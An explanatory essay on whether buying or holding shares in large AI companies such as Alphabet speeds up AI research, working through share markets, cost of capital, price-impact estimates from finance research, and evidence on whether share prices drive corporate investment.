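# Does Owning Shares in Large AI Companies Speed Up AI Research?

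## What does buying a share do, and how could it affect AI research?

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are the large listed technology companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Anyone can buy their shares on a stock exchange, and many people own some without having chosen to. In *What happens when AI giants go public?*, Ali points to retirement funds, pensions and other managed investments as the indirect link between ordinary savers and the AI industry.

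Some of these owners think that AI is advancing too fast to be safe, and they worry that their savings are speeding up AI research, meaning work that makes AI models more capable. The term covers the researchers and the computing power for their experiments. It doesn't cover running existing models for customers, although that uses the same kind of data center and often the same chips.

### Where the money goes

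A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It gives its owner a claim on a proportional part of the company's assets and profits and, usually, a vote on matters such as who sits on the board. Alphabet had about 12.23 billion shares in July 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator. *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Shares Up 3.2%* (Bannon, 2026) gives a price of about $350 per share in mid-September. At that price, $1,000 bought a little under three shares, or roughly one four-billionth of the company. The owner of those shares could expect about 63 cents a quarter in dividends (cash paid to shareholders), plus or minus any change in the shares' price.

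Suppose a saver spends that $1,000 on Alphabet shares through a broker. The exchange matches the order with someone who wants to sell, perhaps a pension fund that needs cash or a trading firm that bought the shares a minute earlier. The seller gets the $1,000 and the saver gets the shares. Alphabet gets nothing, so it has no more money to spend on AI than before. Investors trade existing shares with each other like this on the secondary market.

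A company benefits when investors can trade its shares with each other. The British broker interactive investor gives one reason in *Why do companies list on the stock exchange?*, which is that the original investors will eventually want to sell. If they could never sell, they would pay less for new shares or refuse to buy them.

In the primary market, a company sells newly issued shares and keeps the proceeds. Flat World Knowledge's *1.3 Primary and Secondary Markets* (2020), a chapter of a finance textbook, gives the example of the fitness company Peloton, which sold over $1.16 billion of stock when it went public in 2019. Established companies can also issue new shares. Alphabet did so in June 2026 as part of an equity sale worth $84.8 billion, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026).

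Money can also flow from a company to its shareholders. *The 1% Excise Tax on Stock Repurchases (Buybacks)* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) explains that in a buyback, a firm buys its own shares as an alternative to paying dividends. The shareholders who sell receive the company's cash, and fewer shares remain. The broker Charles Schwab, using S&P data, puts buybacks over ten years at $255.7 billion for Alphabet and $192.0 billion for Microsoft. Alphabet reported $28.3 billion of repurchases in the first half of 2025 and none in the first half of 2026.

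Buybacks complicate the worry that owning shares speeds up AI research, because a company buying back its own shares benefits from a lower price. If it plans to buy a fixed number of shares, a higher price leaves it with less cash for everything else, including AI. If it has instead budgeted a fixed number of dollars, it retires fewer shares at a higher price. So for much of the past decade, the most direct effect of a higher Alphabet share price was to leave Alphabet's cash unchanged or reduce it, not increase it as a worried shareholder might expect.

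### How a company pays for its spending

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for these companies now means mainly data centers and the chips inside them. A company can pay for it with cash from its operations. Free cash flow is the operating cash left after capital expenditure. When free cash flow is negative, the company has to draw on its reserves, borrow, or sell new shares.

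*Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's free cash flow was −$9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with operating cash of $42.3 billion and capital expenditure of $51.4 billion. The company raised far more than the shortfall by issuing $28.7 billion of notes (a form of debt) and $12.4 billion of new shares. It could still report a profit because accountants spread the cost of a data center over the years of its use, while the cash leaves when the company pays the builders and chip suppliers.

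Outside money has a price, which economists call the cost of capital: the yearly return that investors require for funding a company. A planned investment has to beat that return to be worthwhile. The share price and the cost of capital are two views of the same thing, and a simplified case with invented numbers shows why. If investors expect a share to pay $10 a year forever and they require 8% a year, they will pay

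$$\frac{\$10}{0.08} = \$125.$$

Suppose new buyers push the price to $126 without anyone changing their mind about the $10. The return on the share is then 10/126, or about 7.94%. By this measure, a data center that the company expects to return 7.95% a year on its cost is now worth building, though it wasn't before.

Share prices often rise because investors have learned that profits will be higher, and in that case the return they require need not have changed. Someone who buys or avoids a share for moral reasons gives investors no new information about profits, so any effect they have on the price is an effect on the cost of capital.

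### The chain from a shareholder to AI research

For a shareholder to speed up AI research through the share price, five things have to happen:

1. The shareholder's holding raises the share price.
2. The higher price makes money cheaper or easier for the company to get.
3. The company then spends more than it otherwise would.
4. Some of the extra spending goes to AI research.
5. AI research goes faster as a result.

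A higher share price can help a company fund itself. If the company sells new shares, it gets more for each one, or can sell fewer to raise the same sum, which reduces dilution (the fall in each existing share's claim on the company). Lenders may offer it better terms, since a company with a valuable stock looks less likely to default. It can also buy other companies or pay its staff with shares instead of cash.

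Extra spending may not go to research. Alphabet's capital expenditure goes mostly to data centers, servers and chips, and much of that capacity serves customers. Alphabet reported $35.3 billion in research and development expenses for the first half of 2026, but this is also a poor measure of AI research. It covers work on all of the company's products and mostly excludes purchases of the chips researchers use to run experiments. Alphabet includes those purchases in the $80.6 billion it spent on property and equipment in the same six months.

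Most of the chain can be written as a product. Let the price impact be the change in the company's total market value caused by one dollar of net buying, and let the pass-through be the extra dollars that the company invests for each extra dollar of market value. Then

$$\text{extra AI research spending} = \text{dollars bought} \times \text{price impact} \times \text{pass-through} \times \text{research fraction}.$$

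With invented values of 1 for the price impact, 0.1 for the pass-through and 0.3 for the research fraction, a $1,000 purchase leads to $30 of extra research spending. If the pass-through is 0.001 instead, the extra spending is 30 cents. Because these factors are multiplied together, one factor near zero makes the whole effect near zero unless another is correspondingly huge. The estimate also leaves out how much an extra $30 speeds up research, which could be not at all if researchers are short of something that money cannot quickly buy.

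The product is only approximate because the links are not independent. For example, the pass-through is probably higher in a year when the company needs outside money than when it is returning cash to shareholders.

### Buying, holding and the next owner

This question also applies to people who bought their shares years ago. Every existing share always has an owner, so if a saver sells shares or decides not to buy them, another investor holds them instead. In both cases, the right comparison is between a world in which the saver holds the shares and one in which another investor does. Keeping $1,000 of Alphabet shares therefore has nearly the same effect as buying $1,000 of them, apart from taxes and trading costs.

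The two worlds differ in the price at which the other investor is willing to own the share. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2022) shows this in a theoretical model. A large investor who cares about social harm can refuse to hold a harmful company. Ordinary investors then have to hold all of its shares, and because they dislike risk, they do so only for a higher expected return. This lowers the share price, so the company can raise less by issuing new shares. When the model also includes a trader who cares only about profit, that trader buys half of the shares the large investor gives up, which weakens the effect. The half comes from the model's assumptions, not from data, but in general, the more eager other investors are to take the shares, the smaller the effect of giving them up.

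The comparison should also include where the money goes in each case. A saver who avoids Alphabet will put the $1,000 somewhere else, and if they buy Microsoft, they have mostly moved the effect from one AI company to another. If the saver buys Alphabet shares, the seller has $1,000 to reinvest.

### Savers, funds and movements

About 31 million of Alphabet's Class A shares changed hands on an average day in September 2026, by Bannon's figures. That is close to $11 billion, so a $1,000 order was about one part in 11 million of a day's trading. If the price impact were exactly 1, a $1,000 purchase would add $1,000 to Alphabet's market value, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of a cent per share. Prices move in steps of a cent, and one cent on every Alphabet share adds up to about $122 million. The effect can therefore be interpreted as a chance of roughly one in 122,000 that the purchase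 raises the price by a cent.

A large fund, by contrast, can move the price. An order for $10 billion of Alphabet is nearly a full day's trading in its main share class, so a fund would normally spread it over many days to avoid pushing up the price it pays. In the model by Edmans and his co-authors, too, the large investor moves the price, while each ordinary investor is too small to do so alone.

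Owners can also coordinate to divest, which means selling or declining to hold certain shares for moral or political reasons. The best-known example is the movement to divest from fossil fuels. Edmans and colleagues count 1,600 asset owners that have publicly committed to it and that together manage $40 trillion, though only part of that was ever in fossil fuel shares. Even a coordinated movement may need to be very large to have much effect. One estimate, from an interview published by Stanford's business school, is that at least 86% of investors would have to hold only "clean" stocks to change the cost of capital by 1%. A saver who joins a movement adds only their own holding, plus whatever influence they have on others who would not have joined without them.

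Most savers who own shares in large AI companies own them through an index fund, which holds every company in a list, usually in proportion to market value. If these companies make up a quarter of a fund, then $1,000 in the fund includes $250 in them, and the chain from buying a share to AI research applies to that $250. When one saver buys units of an exchange-traded fund from another, the fund may not buy any shares, because it grows only when demand for its units exceeds what existing holders want to sell. A saver also cannot drop Alphabet from the fund and keep the rest, so avoiding the AI companies means either giving up several hundred other companies too or finding a fund that excludes the AI companies.

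### The disagreement about size

Few people who have thought about the link between buying shares and AI research deny that it exists, but they disagree about how strong it is. In the online discussion *Ethical AI investments?*, an investor described selling shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta because they did not want to fund a catastrophe, though they did not expect the sale to change the course of AI. One participant answered that the effect can reasonably be rounded to zero unless the sums are very large, and later guessed that selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares might cut the company's AI spending by $500. Halstead's 2019 talk, *Is impact investing impactful?*, took a similar view of public stock markets in general, but held that people who fund young private companies have more influence. Others think the effect is small but real. One participant in the discussion described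 it as a distant, third-order effect that works through the share price, and another objected that a low probability of making a difference does not make the expected difference negligible. A third view is that the effect depends on whether the company needs outside money. *ashl's Shortform*, a 2026 post, disputes the claim that Microsoft and Google have "infinite war chests" and argues that heavy borrowing in their industry has made the link between share purchases and AI spending more concrete than it used to be.

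## How much does an investor's choice move the share price and the cost of capital?

In the simplest textbook account, a saver who sells shares for moral reasons doesn't move the price, because the saver's worries about AI don't change the company's future profits or the return that other investors require. Suppose investors who care only about money think Alphabet is worth $350 a share, and worried savers sell until the price slips to $349. The other investors then buy the shares, because they can get $350 worth of future profits for $349, and they keep buying until the price is back at $350. Some of the company's owners have changed, but its market value is the same as before.

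This is nearly right, but it leaves out risk. As in the model by Edmans and colleagues, the other investors will hold more of Alphabet only at a discount, which raises the company's cost of capital. The discount can be small, because many investors share the extra risk and each of them can offset most of it. For example, someone who buys Alphabet from the savers and sells Microsoft barely changes their exposure to technology companies.

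### A formula for the effect

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, put numbers on this. They compare two imaginary markets. In one, all investors are alike and hold every company in proportion to its size. In the other, some investors refuse to hold a targeted group of companies, so everyone else has to hold all of it. The resulting rise in the targeted companies' cost of capital, relative to other companies, depends on:

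- $\gamma$, the fraction of investors' wealth that belongs to people who refuse;
- $V$, the targeted companies' fraction of the market's total value;
- $\rho$, the correlation between the returns on the targeted companies and the returns on the rest of the market.

The willing investors have only $1-\gamma$ of the wealth, but they must own all of the targeted shares. For each dollar of their wealth, their holding of those shares therefore grows from $V$ to $V/(1-\gamma)$, an increase of

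$$\frac{V}{1-\gamma} - V = V \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The willing investors can cancel part of the extra risk by selling some of their other shares to the investors who refuse the targeted ones. They can't cancel the remaining risk, which is a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variance of the targeted shares. If $\rho$ were 1, the targeted companies and the others would be perfect substitutes, and the willing investors would need no discount.

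What remains is the price of risk. US stocks have historically returned about 6 percentage points a year more than safe assets, which is the pay investors get for bearing the risk of the whole market. If the targeted shares are about as volatile as the market, the same rate of pay applies to the extra risk, so

$$\text{rise in cost of capital} \approx 6\% \times V \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \times (1-\rho^2).$$

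For their main estimate, Berk and van Binsbergen sorted US companies by whether they belonged to FTSE4Good, an index of companies that meet certain environmental and social standards. Companies outside the index made up 27% of the market's value, and their returns had a 0.93 correlation with those of companies inside it. About 2% of mutual fund money was in funds with ethical criteria. With these inputs, the estimated rise in the cost of capital is 0.0044 percentage points, which would turn 8% into 8.0044%.

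They also tried defining a targeted company as one that no socially conscious fund held. That made the group smaller (18% of the market) but less similar to the rest (a correlation of 0.8), and the effect on the cost of capital was 0.0079 percentage points. The result depends most on the number of ethical investors. Industry groups that promote ethical investing estimate that these investors make up as much as 33% of the market, which gives an effect of 0.106 percentage points. The earlier estimate that 86% of investors would have to divest to move the cost of capital by a full point comes from Berk's interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business about an earlier version of the paper. His other figures in that interview were slightly lower than the later ones, at 0.0035 percentage points, or 0.08 with a generous count of ethical investors.

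Berk and van Binsbergen then looked for the effect in real prices. They used FTSE4Good membership data from 2002 to 2021 to measure how a company's share price changed in the quarter it joined or left the index. The estimated effect of joining was a 0.24% rise in price, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Companies inside the index also had about the same average returns as companies outside it.

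This test is good evidence that ethical index investing had little effect at the scale it had reached, but much weaker evidence about the effect of each dollar, because so little money followed the index. The Vanguard fund that tracks it, which was the largest social index fund in the world, had $12 billion in 2021, in a US stock market worth about $50 trillion. If a company joined the index, the fund would buy about 0.03% of its shares. Even if every dollar of buying added $5 to the company's value, its price would rise by only about 0.15%, too little for the test to detect. All ethical index funds together had about $200 billion, but they don't all use the same list. FTSE4Good also wouldn't help a saver avoid AI, because its members include Microsoft and Amazon, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

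### The large AI companies in the formula

Most divestment campaigns target an industry that is a small part of the stock market. The large AI companies are a big part of it, so if some investors refuse to hold them, the others must take on much more of the same risk. The table applies the formula to an industry that makes up 2% of the market and to the four AI companies, assuming they make up 25%. The correlations are also assumptions.

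| Target | Share of market | Correlation with the rest | Rise if 0.1% of wealth divests | Rise if 2% divests | Rise if 33% divests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small industry | 2% | 0.8 | 0.00004 points | 0.0009 points | 0.02 points |
| The large AI companies | 25% | 0.9 | 0.0003 points | 0.006 points | 0.14 points |
| The large AI companies | 25% | 0.8 | 0.0005 points | 0.011 points | 0.27 points |

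At the same correlation, the effect on the AI companies is 12.5 times the effect on the small industry. The difference from Berk and van Binsbergen's own estimate is smaller, because their targeted group was also about a quarter of the market. But their group was spread over many industries, so it moved closely with the rest of the market. Four companies that all depend on AI are probably harder to replace with other shares, and lowering the correlation from 0.93 to 0.8 multiplies the effect by about 2.7. The AI companies' shares may also be more volatile than the market. If their variance is 1.5 times the market's, the figures in the last two rows rise by half.

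The effect is still small. People who avoid AI companies because of safety worries almost certainly own much less than 2% of the market, and even at 2%, the highest figure in the table is about 0.01 percentage points.

But the effect is small mostly because few people divest. A saver who wants to know what their own $1,000 does needs the effect per dollar, which is the price impact. Calculating it from the formula also requires knowing how much the share price falls when investors require a higher return. For a company with growing profits, a permanent rise of 0.01 percentage points might lower the price by about 0.25%. The fall is smaller for a company whose profits come sooner. Berk and van Binsbergen's 0.0044 percentage points would then lower the price by 0.11%. This fall came from investors selling 2% of the companies' shares, so each dollar of selling reduced the companies' market value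 by about 5.5 cents.

The same method works for a single company. Suppose that Alphabet is 6% of the market, that its correlation with the rest is 0.7 and that its variance is three times the market's, which is not unusual for a single stock. If a saver sells for good and buys other shares, the price impact is about

$$25 \times 0.06 \times 0.06 \times (1-0.7^2) \times 3 \approx 0.14.$$

So $1,000 of selling would lower Alphabet's market value by about $140, even if all other investors are free to trade and care only about risk and return. With the other inputs unchanged, the same sale would lower the value of a company that makes up 0.01% of the market by about 25 cents. The claim that other investors absorb the sale is very accurate for a small company but noticeably less accurate for one of the largest in the world.

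### Why other investors may not step in

The formula assumes that everyone who isn't divesting is ready to buy. But much of the money in the stock market belongs to funds that follow fixed rules and don't buy a share just because it has become a bit cheaper. Economists measure how strongly investors respond to price by the demand elasticity, the percentage by which investors reduce their holdings when the price rises by 1%. When the elasticity is high, a tiny price change is enough to attract a buyer or seller, but when it is low (inelastic demand), the price has to move a lot. In simple cases, the price impact is 1 divided by the elasticity.

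The best-known argument for low elasticity is Gabaix and Koijen's inelastic markets hypothesis. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021) estimates that moving $1 from bonds into US stocks raises the total value of the stock market by about $5, with a range of $3 to $8. The $5 estimate corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2.

An example based on their model shows how $1 meant for stocks can raise the stock market's value by $5. Suppose one fund owns the whole stock market and must keep 80% of its money in stocks. It has $80 of stocks and $20 of bonds. A saver puts in another $1.25, of which the fund should spend $1 on stocks. Nobody else has any stocks to sell, so the fund bids up the price. The higher price makes the fund richer, so it must hold still more in stocks. The price stops rising when the stocks are worth $85, because $85 of stocks and $21.25 of bonds is again 80%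 in stocks.

Gabaix and Koijen argue that few investors sell on a large scale when stocks get expensive. Mutual funds and pension funds keep a fairly stable fraction of their money in stocks from year to year. Hedge funds, which economists often expect to trade against mispricing, own less than 5% of the stock market, and they sold during the 2008 financial crisis, when prices were low. On average, two investor groups exchange shares worth only about 0.6% of the market with each other each quarter.

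To estimate the effect, Gabaix and Koijen needed purchases that were not reactions to economic news. They took the changes in many institutions' holdings, removed the part that the institutions had in common, and used what remained for the largest ones. If one very large institution buys for its own reasons and the whole market rises, the purchase probably caused the rise. Most economists did not expect the result. Before the paper was public, Gabaix and Koijen asked them how much a $1 billion purchase of US stocks would raise the market's value, and the median answer was zero.

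### One company compared with the whole market

The figure of 5 applies to money that enters or leaves the stock market as a whole. The figure for a single company is smaller because investors can replace one company's shares more easily than stocks in general. If Ford becomes expensive, for example, they can switch to General Motors. Gabaix and Koijen collected earlier estimates for single companies and found that they cluster around 1. Chang, Hong and Liskovich estimated between 0.7 and 2.5 by studying companies that moved between two indexes. Pavlova and Sikorskaya also used index changes and got 1.5, while Schmickler got 0.8 by studying what funds bought with their dividends. In the standard theory, the figure for a typical single company is less than 0.001.

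For groups of similar companies, such as all small companies, the estimates are around 5. If one saver swaps Alphabet for Microsoft, the buyers of Alphabet can make the opposite swap. But if a divestment movement sells all four AI companies at once, the buyers have to give up something less similar, so the price impact is probably higher than it would be for one company.

The effect also depends on where the saver moves the money. Suppose a saver has $1,000 in an index fund, of which $250 is in the large AI companies. If they switch to a fund without those companies, and the price impact is 1, the AI companies lose $250 of market value and other companies gain. If they instead move the whole $1,000 into bonds, and the price impact for the market is 5, stocks lose $5,000 of value, of which the AI companies' share is about $1,250. On these numbers, leaving the stock market lowers the AI companies'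 value about five times as much as switching funds, although most of the loss falls on companies the saver has no objection to.

Other research starts from trading records. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, models the buy and sell orders that traders would place if the price moved. Few of these orders are close to the current price, so even a moderate purchase uses them up. He also arrives at a price impact of about 1, higher for volatile shares and lower for companies with a large fraction of their shares changing hands each day. At least 0.25% of Alphabet's market value is traded daily, counting only the $11 billion in its main share class. If a typical company's shares change hands once a year, the typical figure is 0.4%, so Alphabet's trading looks ordinary relative to its size, even though its shares are liquid enough for a saver to sell $1,000 of them instantly.

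Some estimates from trading records are much higher, around 15. Gabaix and Koijen suggest that these measure something different. A fund that wants to buy a large amount splits the order into many small ones, and other funds may be following the same strategy, so one small purchase often means more are coming, and the price reacts to the whole series. A saver's single $1,000 order isn't part of such a series, so a figure of 15 would overstate its effect.

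### Companies that join an index

When a company joins the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, the funds that track the index have to buy its shares regardless of its expected profits. This makes joining the index the closest thing to an experiment on how buying shares affects their price. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2025) found that joining raised a company's share price by an average of 7.4% in the 1990s but by less than 1% in the past decade. Companies that left the index saw large price falls in the 1990s, but an average change of only 0.1% between 2010 and 2020.

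At first sight, this is evidence against the inelastic markets hypothesis. Index funds grew a lot over this period, so they should have had to buy a larger part of each company added to an index. If they now buy 10% of a company's shares and the price rises by 1%, the price impact is only 0.1% for each 1% of shares bought.

There are at least two reasons to think that the true figure is higher. First, investors can often predict which companies will join the S&P 500, and those who do can buy early and sell to the index funds on the day the company joins. The price then rises before the event, so a study of the event will miss that rise. Second, many new members come from a related index of smaller companies, so the funds that track that index sell while the S&P 500 funds buy, and net buying is much less than 10%. Alpha Architect, an investment research site, lists both among the explanations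 that Greenwood and Sammon investigate, along with the possibility that markets have become more liquid and efficient. If that last explanation is right, estimates of price impact from the 1990s are too high for today's market. We can't separate these explanations using the index effect alone, but it is a good reason not to assume that price impact is always 1 or 2.

### A model with passive funds

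The formula from Berk and van Binsbergen and the measured price impacts differ widely. *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2025) shows how much of the difference passive funds can account for. Its model has 500 companies of equal size. Green investors drop the five most polluting companies each year for ten years. Passive investors hold the whole market and never buy what the green investors sell, so active investors have to buy all of it. The fewer active investors there are, the more risk each one has to carry.

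If green investors are 5% of the market and half of the others are active, the cost of capital of the most polluting companies rises by 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points, close to Berk and van Binsbergen's result. If green investors are 15% and only a tenth of the others are active, it rises by 0.18 to 0.24 points, and the share price falls by 2.8% to 6.3%. A tenth is plausible even though active funds hold about as much as passive ones, because many active funds stay close to the index their clients compare them with, and others rarely trade.

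Dividing these price falls by the fraction of shares that green investors sell gives a price impact of about 0.04 to 0.1 in the first case and 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. Both ranges are still lower than most measured price impacts. Cheng and colleagues compare their results with Van der Beck's estimate that $1 flowing into ethical funds' stocks raises their value by $0.70, and conclude that the fraction of investors who are truly active could be even less than a tenth.

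Two of their variations are relevant to AI companies. In the first, they make one of the polluting companies four times as large and the other four correspondingly smaller. With few active investors, the large company's share price falls by 7.4% to 12.6%, while the smaller companies' prices fall by 0.8% to 2.1%. As in the formula, the large company's price falls more because investors can easily take on a small extra risk but need to be paid for a big one. Its fall implies a price impact of 0.5 to 0.8. The large company is still only 0.8% of the model's market, whereas Alphabet's share of the real market may be more than seven times as large.

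In the second variation, the polluting companies share a risk that climate policy will hurt all of them. Active investors who buy their shares can't diversify this risk away, so the cost of capital rises by more, between 0.22 and 1.36 percentage points depending on how severe the shared risk is. The large AI companies also share a risk that AI will earn less than they are spending on it. Nobody has calibrated the model for this case, but the effect should go in the same direction.

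Real prices also provide some evidence that index funds affect the largest companies most. Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng argue in *Tracking Biased Weights* that when money flows into funds that weight companies by market value, the funds mainly buy shares that enthusiastic investors have already made expensive, which pushes prices further from what the companies are worth. In their data from 2000 to 2019, a portfolio that bought smaller S&P 500 companies and bet against larger ones earned 10% a year, while size made no such difference among companies outside the index. That result is not a reliable forecast, because it predates most of the AI boom and the largest companies have since done very well. But it suggests that fund flows can move the share prices of even very large companies.

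### Doubts about the estimates

Several recent papers argue that economists have been measuring demand elasticity badly. The most critical, *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* (van Binsbergen, David and Opp, 2026), finds that common methods give elasticities that are wrong by orders of magnitude or even have the wrong sign. (Van Binsbergen also co-wrote the formula above, so this is partly a continuation of the same disagreement.) Its main objection is that the methods treat shares like ordinary goods, for which only today's price matters, when investors also care about what the price will do next. Suppose a share with a 4% dividend yield becomes 1% too expensive. If the price will be back to normal in a year, holding the share lowers the investor's return by a percentage point, which is a strong reason to sell. If the price will stay high forever, holding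 it lowers the return by only about 0.04 points a year, so there is little reason to sell. The same investor would look very elastic in the first case and very inelastic in the second.

Davis, Kargar and Li use a similar idea to defend the low estimates in *Why is Asset Demand Inelastic?* (2024). They find that price movements predict later returns only weakly, and that each share has risks which other shares can't reproduce. Investors who know this have little reason to trade aggressively against price changes, so demand can be inelastic without anyone making a mistake.

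Another problem arises when companies are close substitutes, as Alphabet and Microsoft may be. If heavy buying of Alphabet pushes up both companies' shares, Alphabet's owners have no reason to switch to Microsoft. A researcher who looks only at Alphabet's price will conclude that the owners don't respond to prices. *Demand-System Asset Pricing* (Fuchs, Fukuda and Neuhann, 2025) shows that the measured elasticity can then be close to 1 even if the true one is almost infinite. The bias is smaller for broad groups of shares, so it casts more doubt on the figure of 1 for single companies than on the figure of 5 for the market.

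Corrections can also make the estimated price impact larger. *Demand Elasticity in Dynamic Asset Pricing*, another recent working paper, points out that a change in the supply of a share alters its risk as well as its expected return. In a calibrated model, the usual method captures only about 40% of the true slope of the demand curve, which would mean that prices respond more than the standard estimates imply. Wang (2025), in *Estimating Investor Demand Elasticity with Endogenous Firm Responses*, makes a moderate correction in the other direction. When fund purchases push up a company's share price, the company may issue shares, which can improve its prospects. Wang attributes about 29% of the initial price rise to these improvements. Excluding them raises the estimated elasticity from 1.2 to 1.7 and lowers the price impact from about 0.8 to about 0.6.

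Part of this dispute doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to own AI shares, because they need to know the price impact rather than the elasticity. The elasticity is how much investors would respond to a price change if nothing else happened. The price impact is how much a purchase moves the price after everyone has adjusted. *Expectations and Inelastic Markets* (Bastianello, 2026) shows that one generally can't be inferred from the other, because a purchase can also change what other investors expect. A study of prices after a purchase that carried no news can therefore be useful even if it gets the elasticity wrong. But most of the published figures come from purchases that other investors could partly predict, or that may have carried some information, so the criticism still makes them less certain.

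### Do the price effects last?

A company can't benefit much from a brief rise in its share price, and some price effects do fade. Coval and Stafford studied mutual funds that had to sell shares because their clients were withdrawing money. The prices of those shares fell and later recovered, according to the summary in *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026). One would expect this when sellers are in a hurry, because the first buyers demand a discount for acting quickly, and the discount disappears when slower investors notice the bargain.

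A saver who avoids AI companies on principle doesn't plan to buy the shares back later, unlike a fund that sells because it needs cash. Other investors have to hold the extra shares for as long as the saver stays away, and they need a higher return throughout. Gabaix and Koijen argue for this reason that a permanent change in demand has a permanent effect on the price, and they find that the effects of flows in their data are long-lasting. Their data can show that prices don't bounce back within a few quarters, but showing that an effect lasts for decades is much harder because so much else moves prices in that time.

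The price impact also depends on how long investors expect the change to last. The calculation for Alphabet above gave a price impact of 0.14 for a saver who leaves for good. If other investors knew the saver would return in a year, they would need the extra return for only one year, and the price impact would be less than 0.01. This may also partly explain why theoretical predictions vary so much. For the whole stock market, the same arithmetic gives 1.5 for a permanent change and 0.06 for a change that lasts one year, while Gabaix and Koijen report 0.05 to 0.1 for standard models.

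Prices depend on expectations, so they can move before anyone trades. In the model by Cheng and colleagues, about 70% of the price effect of dropping a company ten years from now appears immediately. A divestment movement that investors expect to grow would therefore have much of its effect early, and a member who later sells as expected would add little.

If divestment makes a company's shares cheap, the company can also buy some back. The buyback can raise the price again, but it uses cash that the company could have spent on data centers.

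### A range for a very large company

A price impact between 0.1 and 2 seems reasonable when an investor sells other shares to make a lasting purchase of shares in a single very large company. The low end is close to what the formula gives for Alphabet and to a simple reading of the recent index effect. The high end is near the top of the older estimates from index changes. A company's large size could lower the impact, because its shares have close substitutes among other large technology companies, or raise it, because its shares represent a lot of risk for other investors to absorb.

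A fair single guess is 0.5. This is below the usual estimate of 1, because the shrinking index effect and the existence of close substitutes both suggest that 1 is too high for these companies. It is well above the formula's 0.14, which leaves out passive funds. The figure could be higher, perhaps as high as 5, for a movement that sells shares in all of the large AI companies together, or for savers who leave the stock market entirely.

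If the price impact is 0.5, buying $1,000 of Alphabet shares raises the company's market value by about $500. A lasting purchase of $10 billion would raise it by $5 billion, or about 0.12%, and lower Alphabet's cost of capital by about 0.005 percentage points.

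## Do companies invest more when their share price rises?

Companies whose share prices rise tend to invest more afterward, but this could be true even if share prices had no effect on investment. Suppose Alphabet discovers that far more customers want its AI services than it expected. Investors hear about the demand and bid up the shares, and Alphabet builds more data centers to serve it. The demand causes both the higher share price and the extra spending, and neither of those causes the other.

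Someone who buys or avoids a company's shares for moral reasons moves the share price without changing demand for its products. To learn how such price changes affect the company's spending, economists need price changes unrelated to its prospects, and those are rare.

### What Tobin's q predicts

Most of this research uses a ratio that the economist James Tobin made famous:

$$q = \frac{\text{market value of the company}}{\text{cost of replacing its assets}}.$$

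If a company's assets would cost $100 billion to replace and investors value the company at $120 billion, its q is 1.2. Another $1 spent on similar assets then adds $1.20 to the company's value, so the company should keep expanding until new assets are worth no more than they cost. In this theory, it doesn't matter why q is high or low. If worried savers sell their shares and the company's value slips to $119 billion, the company has slightly less reason to build.

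The theory is hard to apply to a company like Alphabet. At $350 a share, Alphabet is worth about $4.3 trillion, many times what it would cost to rebuild its data centers and offices. Much of that value comes from its search and advertising business, which another data center wouldn't duplicate. So Alphabet's high q doesn't show that its next data center is worth more than it costs. Changes in q are more informative than its level, and most studies look at whether a company invests more when its own q rises.

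Share prices predict investment. Barro (1989), in *The Stock Market and Investment*, found that changes in share prices predicted total US business investment much better than q did, even after he accounted for companies' profits. But higher share prices may not be causing the investment, because investors may see the same opportunities as managers.

### Is the stock market a sideshow?

Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1990), in *The Stock Market and Investment*, asked whether the market affects investment or is only a "sideshow". They describe four reasons why a high share price might come before high investment. The price may only reflect what managers already know. Managers may learn something from it. It may make money cheaper to raise. Or managers may fear being fired, or having their company taken over, if they ignore what shareholders want. A saver's purchase could affect investment through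 any of the last three, but not through the first. It could even mislead managers into thinking that investors have good news about the company.

Morck and his co-authors used data on US companies from 1960 to 1987 to compare the growth of each company's investment over three years with its share returns, adjusted for the movement of the whole market. They held constant the growth in the company's sales and cash flow, as a rough measure of its prospects. A company whose shares beat the market by 30% over three years increased its investment by about 10% more than otherwise similar companies.

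They nevertheless concluded that the market was not very central to investment. Growth in sales and cash flow explained 20.8% of the variation in investment growth, and adding share returns raised this only to 24.6%. But the 10% matters more to a saver than this low explanatory power. Investment varies enormously for many reasons, so share prices can explain little of the variation even if each price change has a noticeable effect.

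Alphabet's capital expenditure ran at about $206 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If Alphabet responded like the average company in this study, a 30% rise in its share price would add $1.3 trillion to its market value and raise its investment by 10%, or about $21 billion a year. That is a pass-through of 1.6 cents a year for each extra dollar of market value. (All pass-through figures here are per year, because a company can respond every year for as long as its value stays higher.) This estimate is probably too high, because some of the 1.6 cents must come from good news about a company's prospects that sales and cash flow don't capture.

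Morck and colleagues also found some evidence against the idea that share prices affect investment mainly because companies need to raise money. The estimated effect of share returns barely changed when they accounted for whether a company had issued shares or debt. Small companies, which one would expect to depend more on outside money, responded somewhat less than other companies.

### Companies that need to sell shares

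Size may be a poor way to identify companies that need outside money, since many small companies have no debt and more cash than they can use. In *When Does the Market Matter?*, Baker, Stein and Wurgler (2003) instead look for "equity-dependent" companies, which have to sell new shares to fund their next project.

Suppose a company's managers believe its shares trade at 80% of what they are worth, and a project costs $80 million and will be worth $90 million. To raise the $80 million, the company must sell shares that the managers believe are worth $100 million. By their reckoning, existing owners would gain $10 million from the project but lose $20 million by selling shares too cheaply, so the managers turn down a good project. A company with $80 million in the bank would go ahead regardless of its share price.

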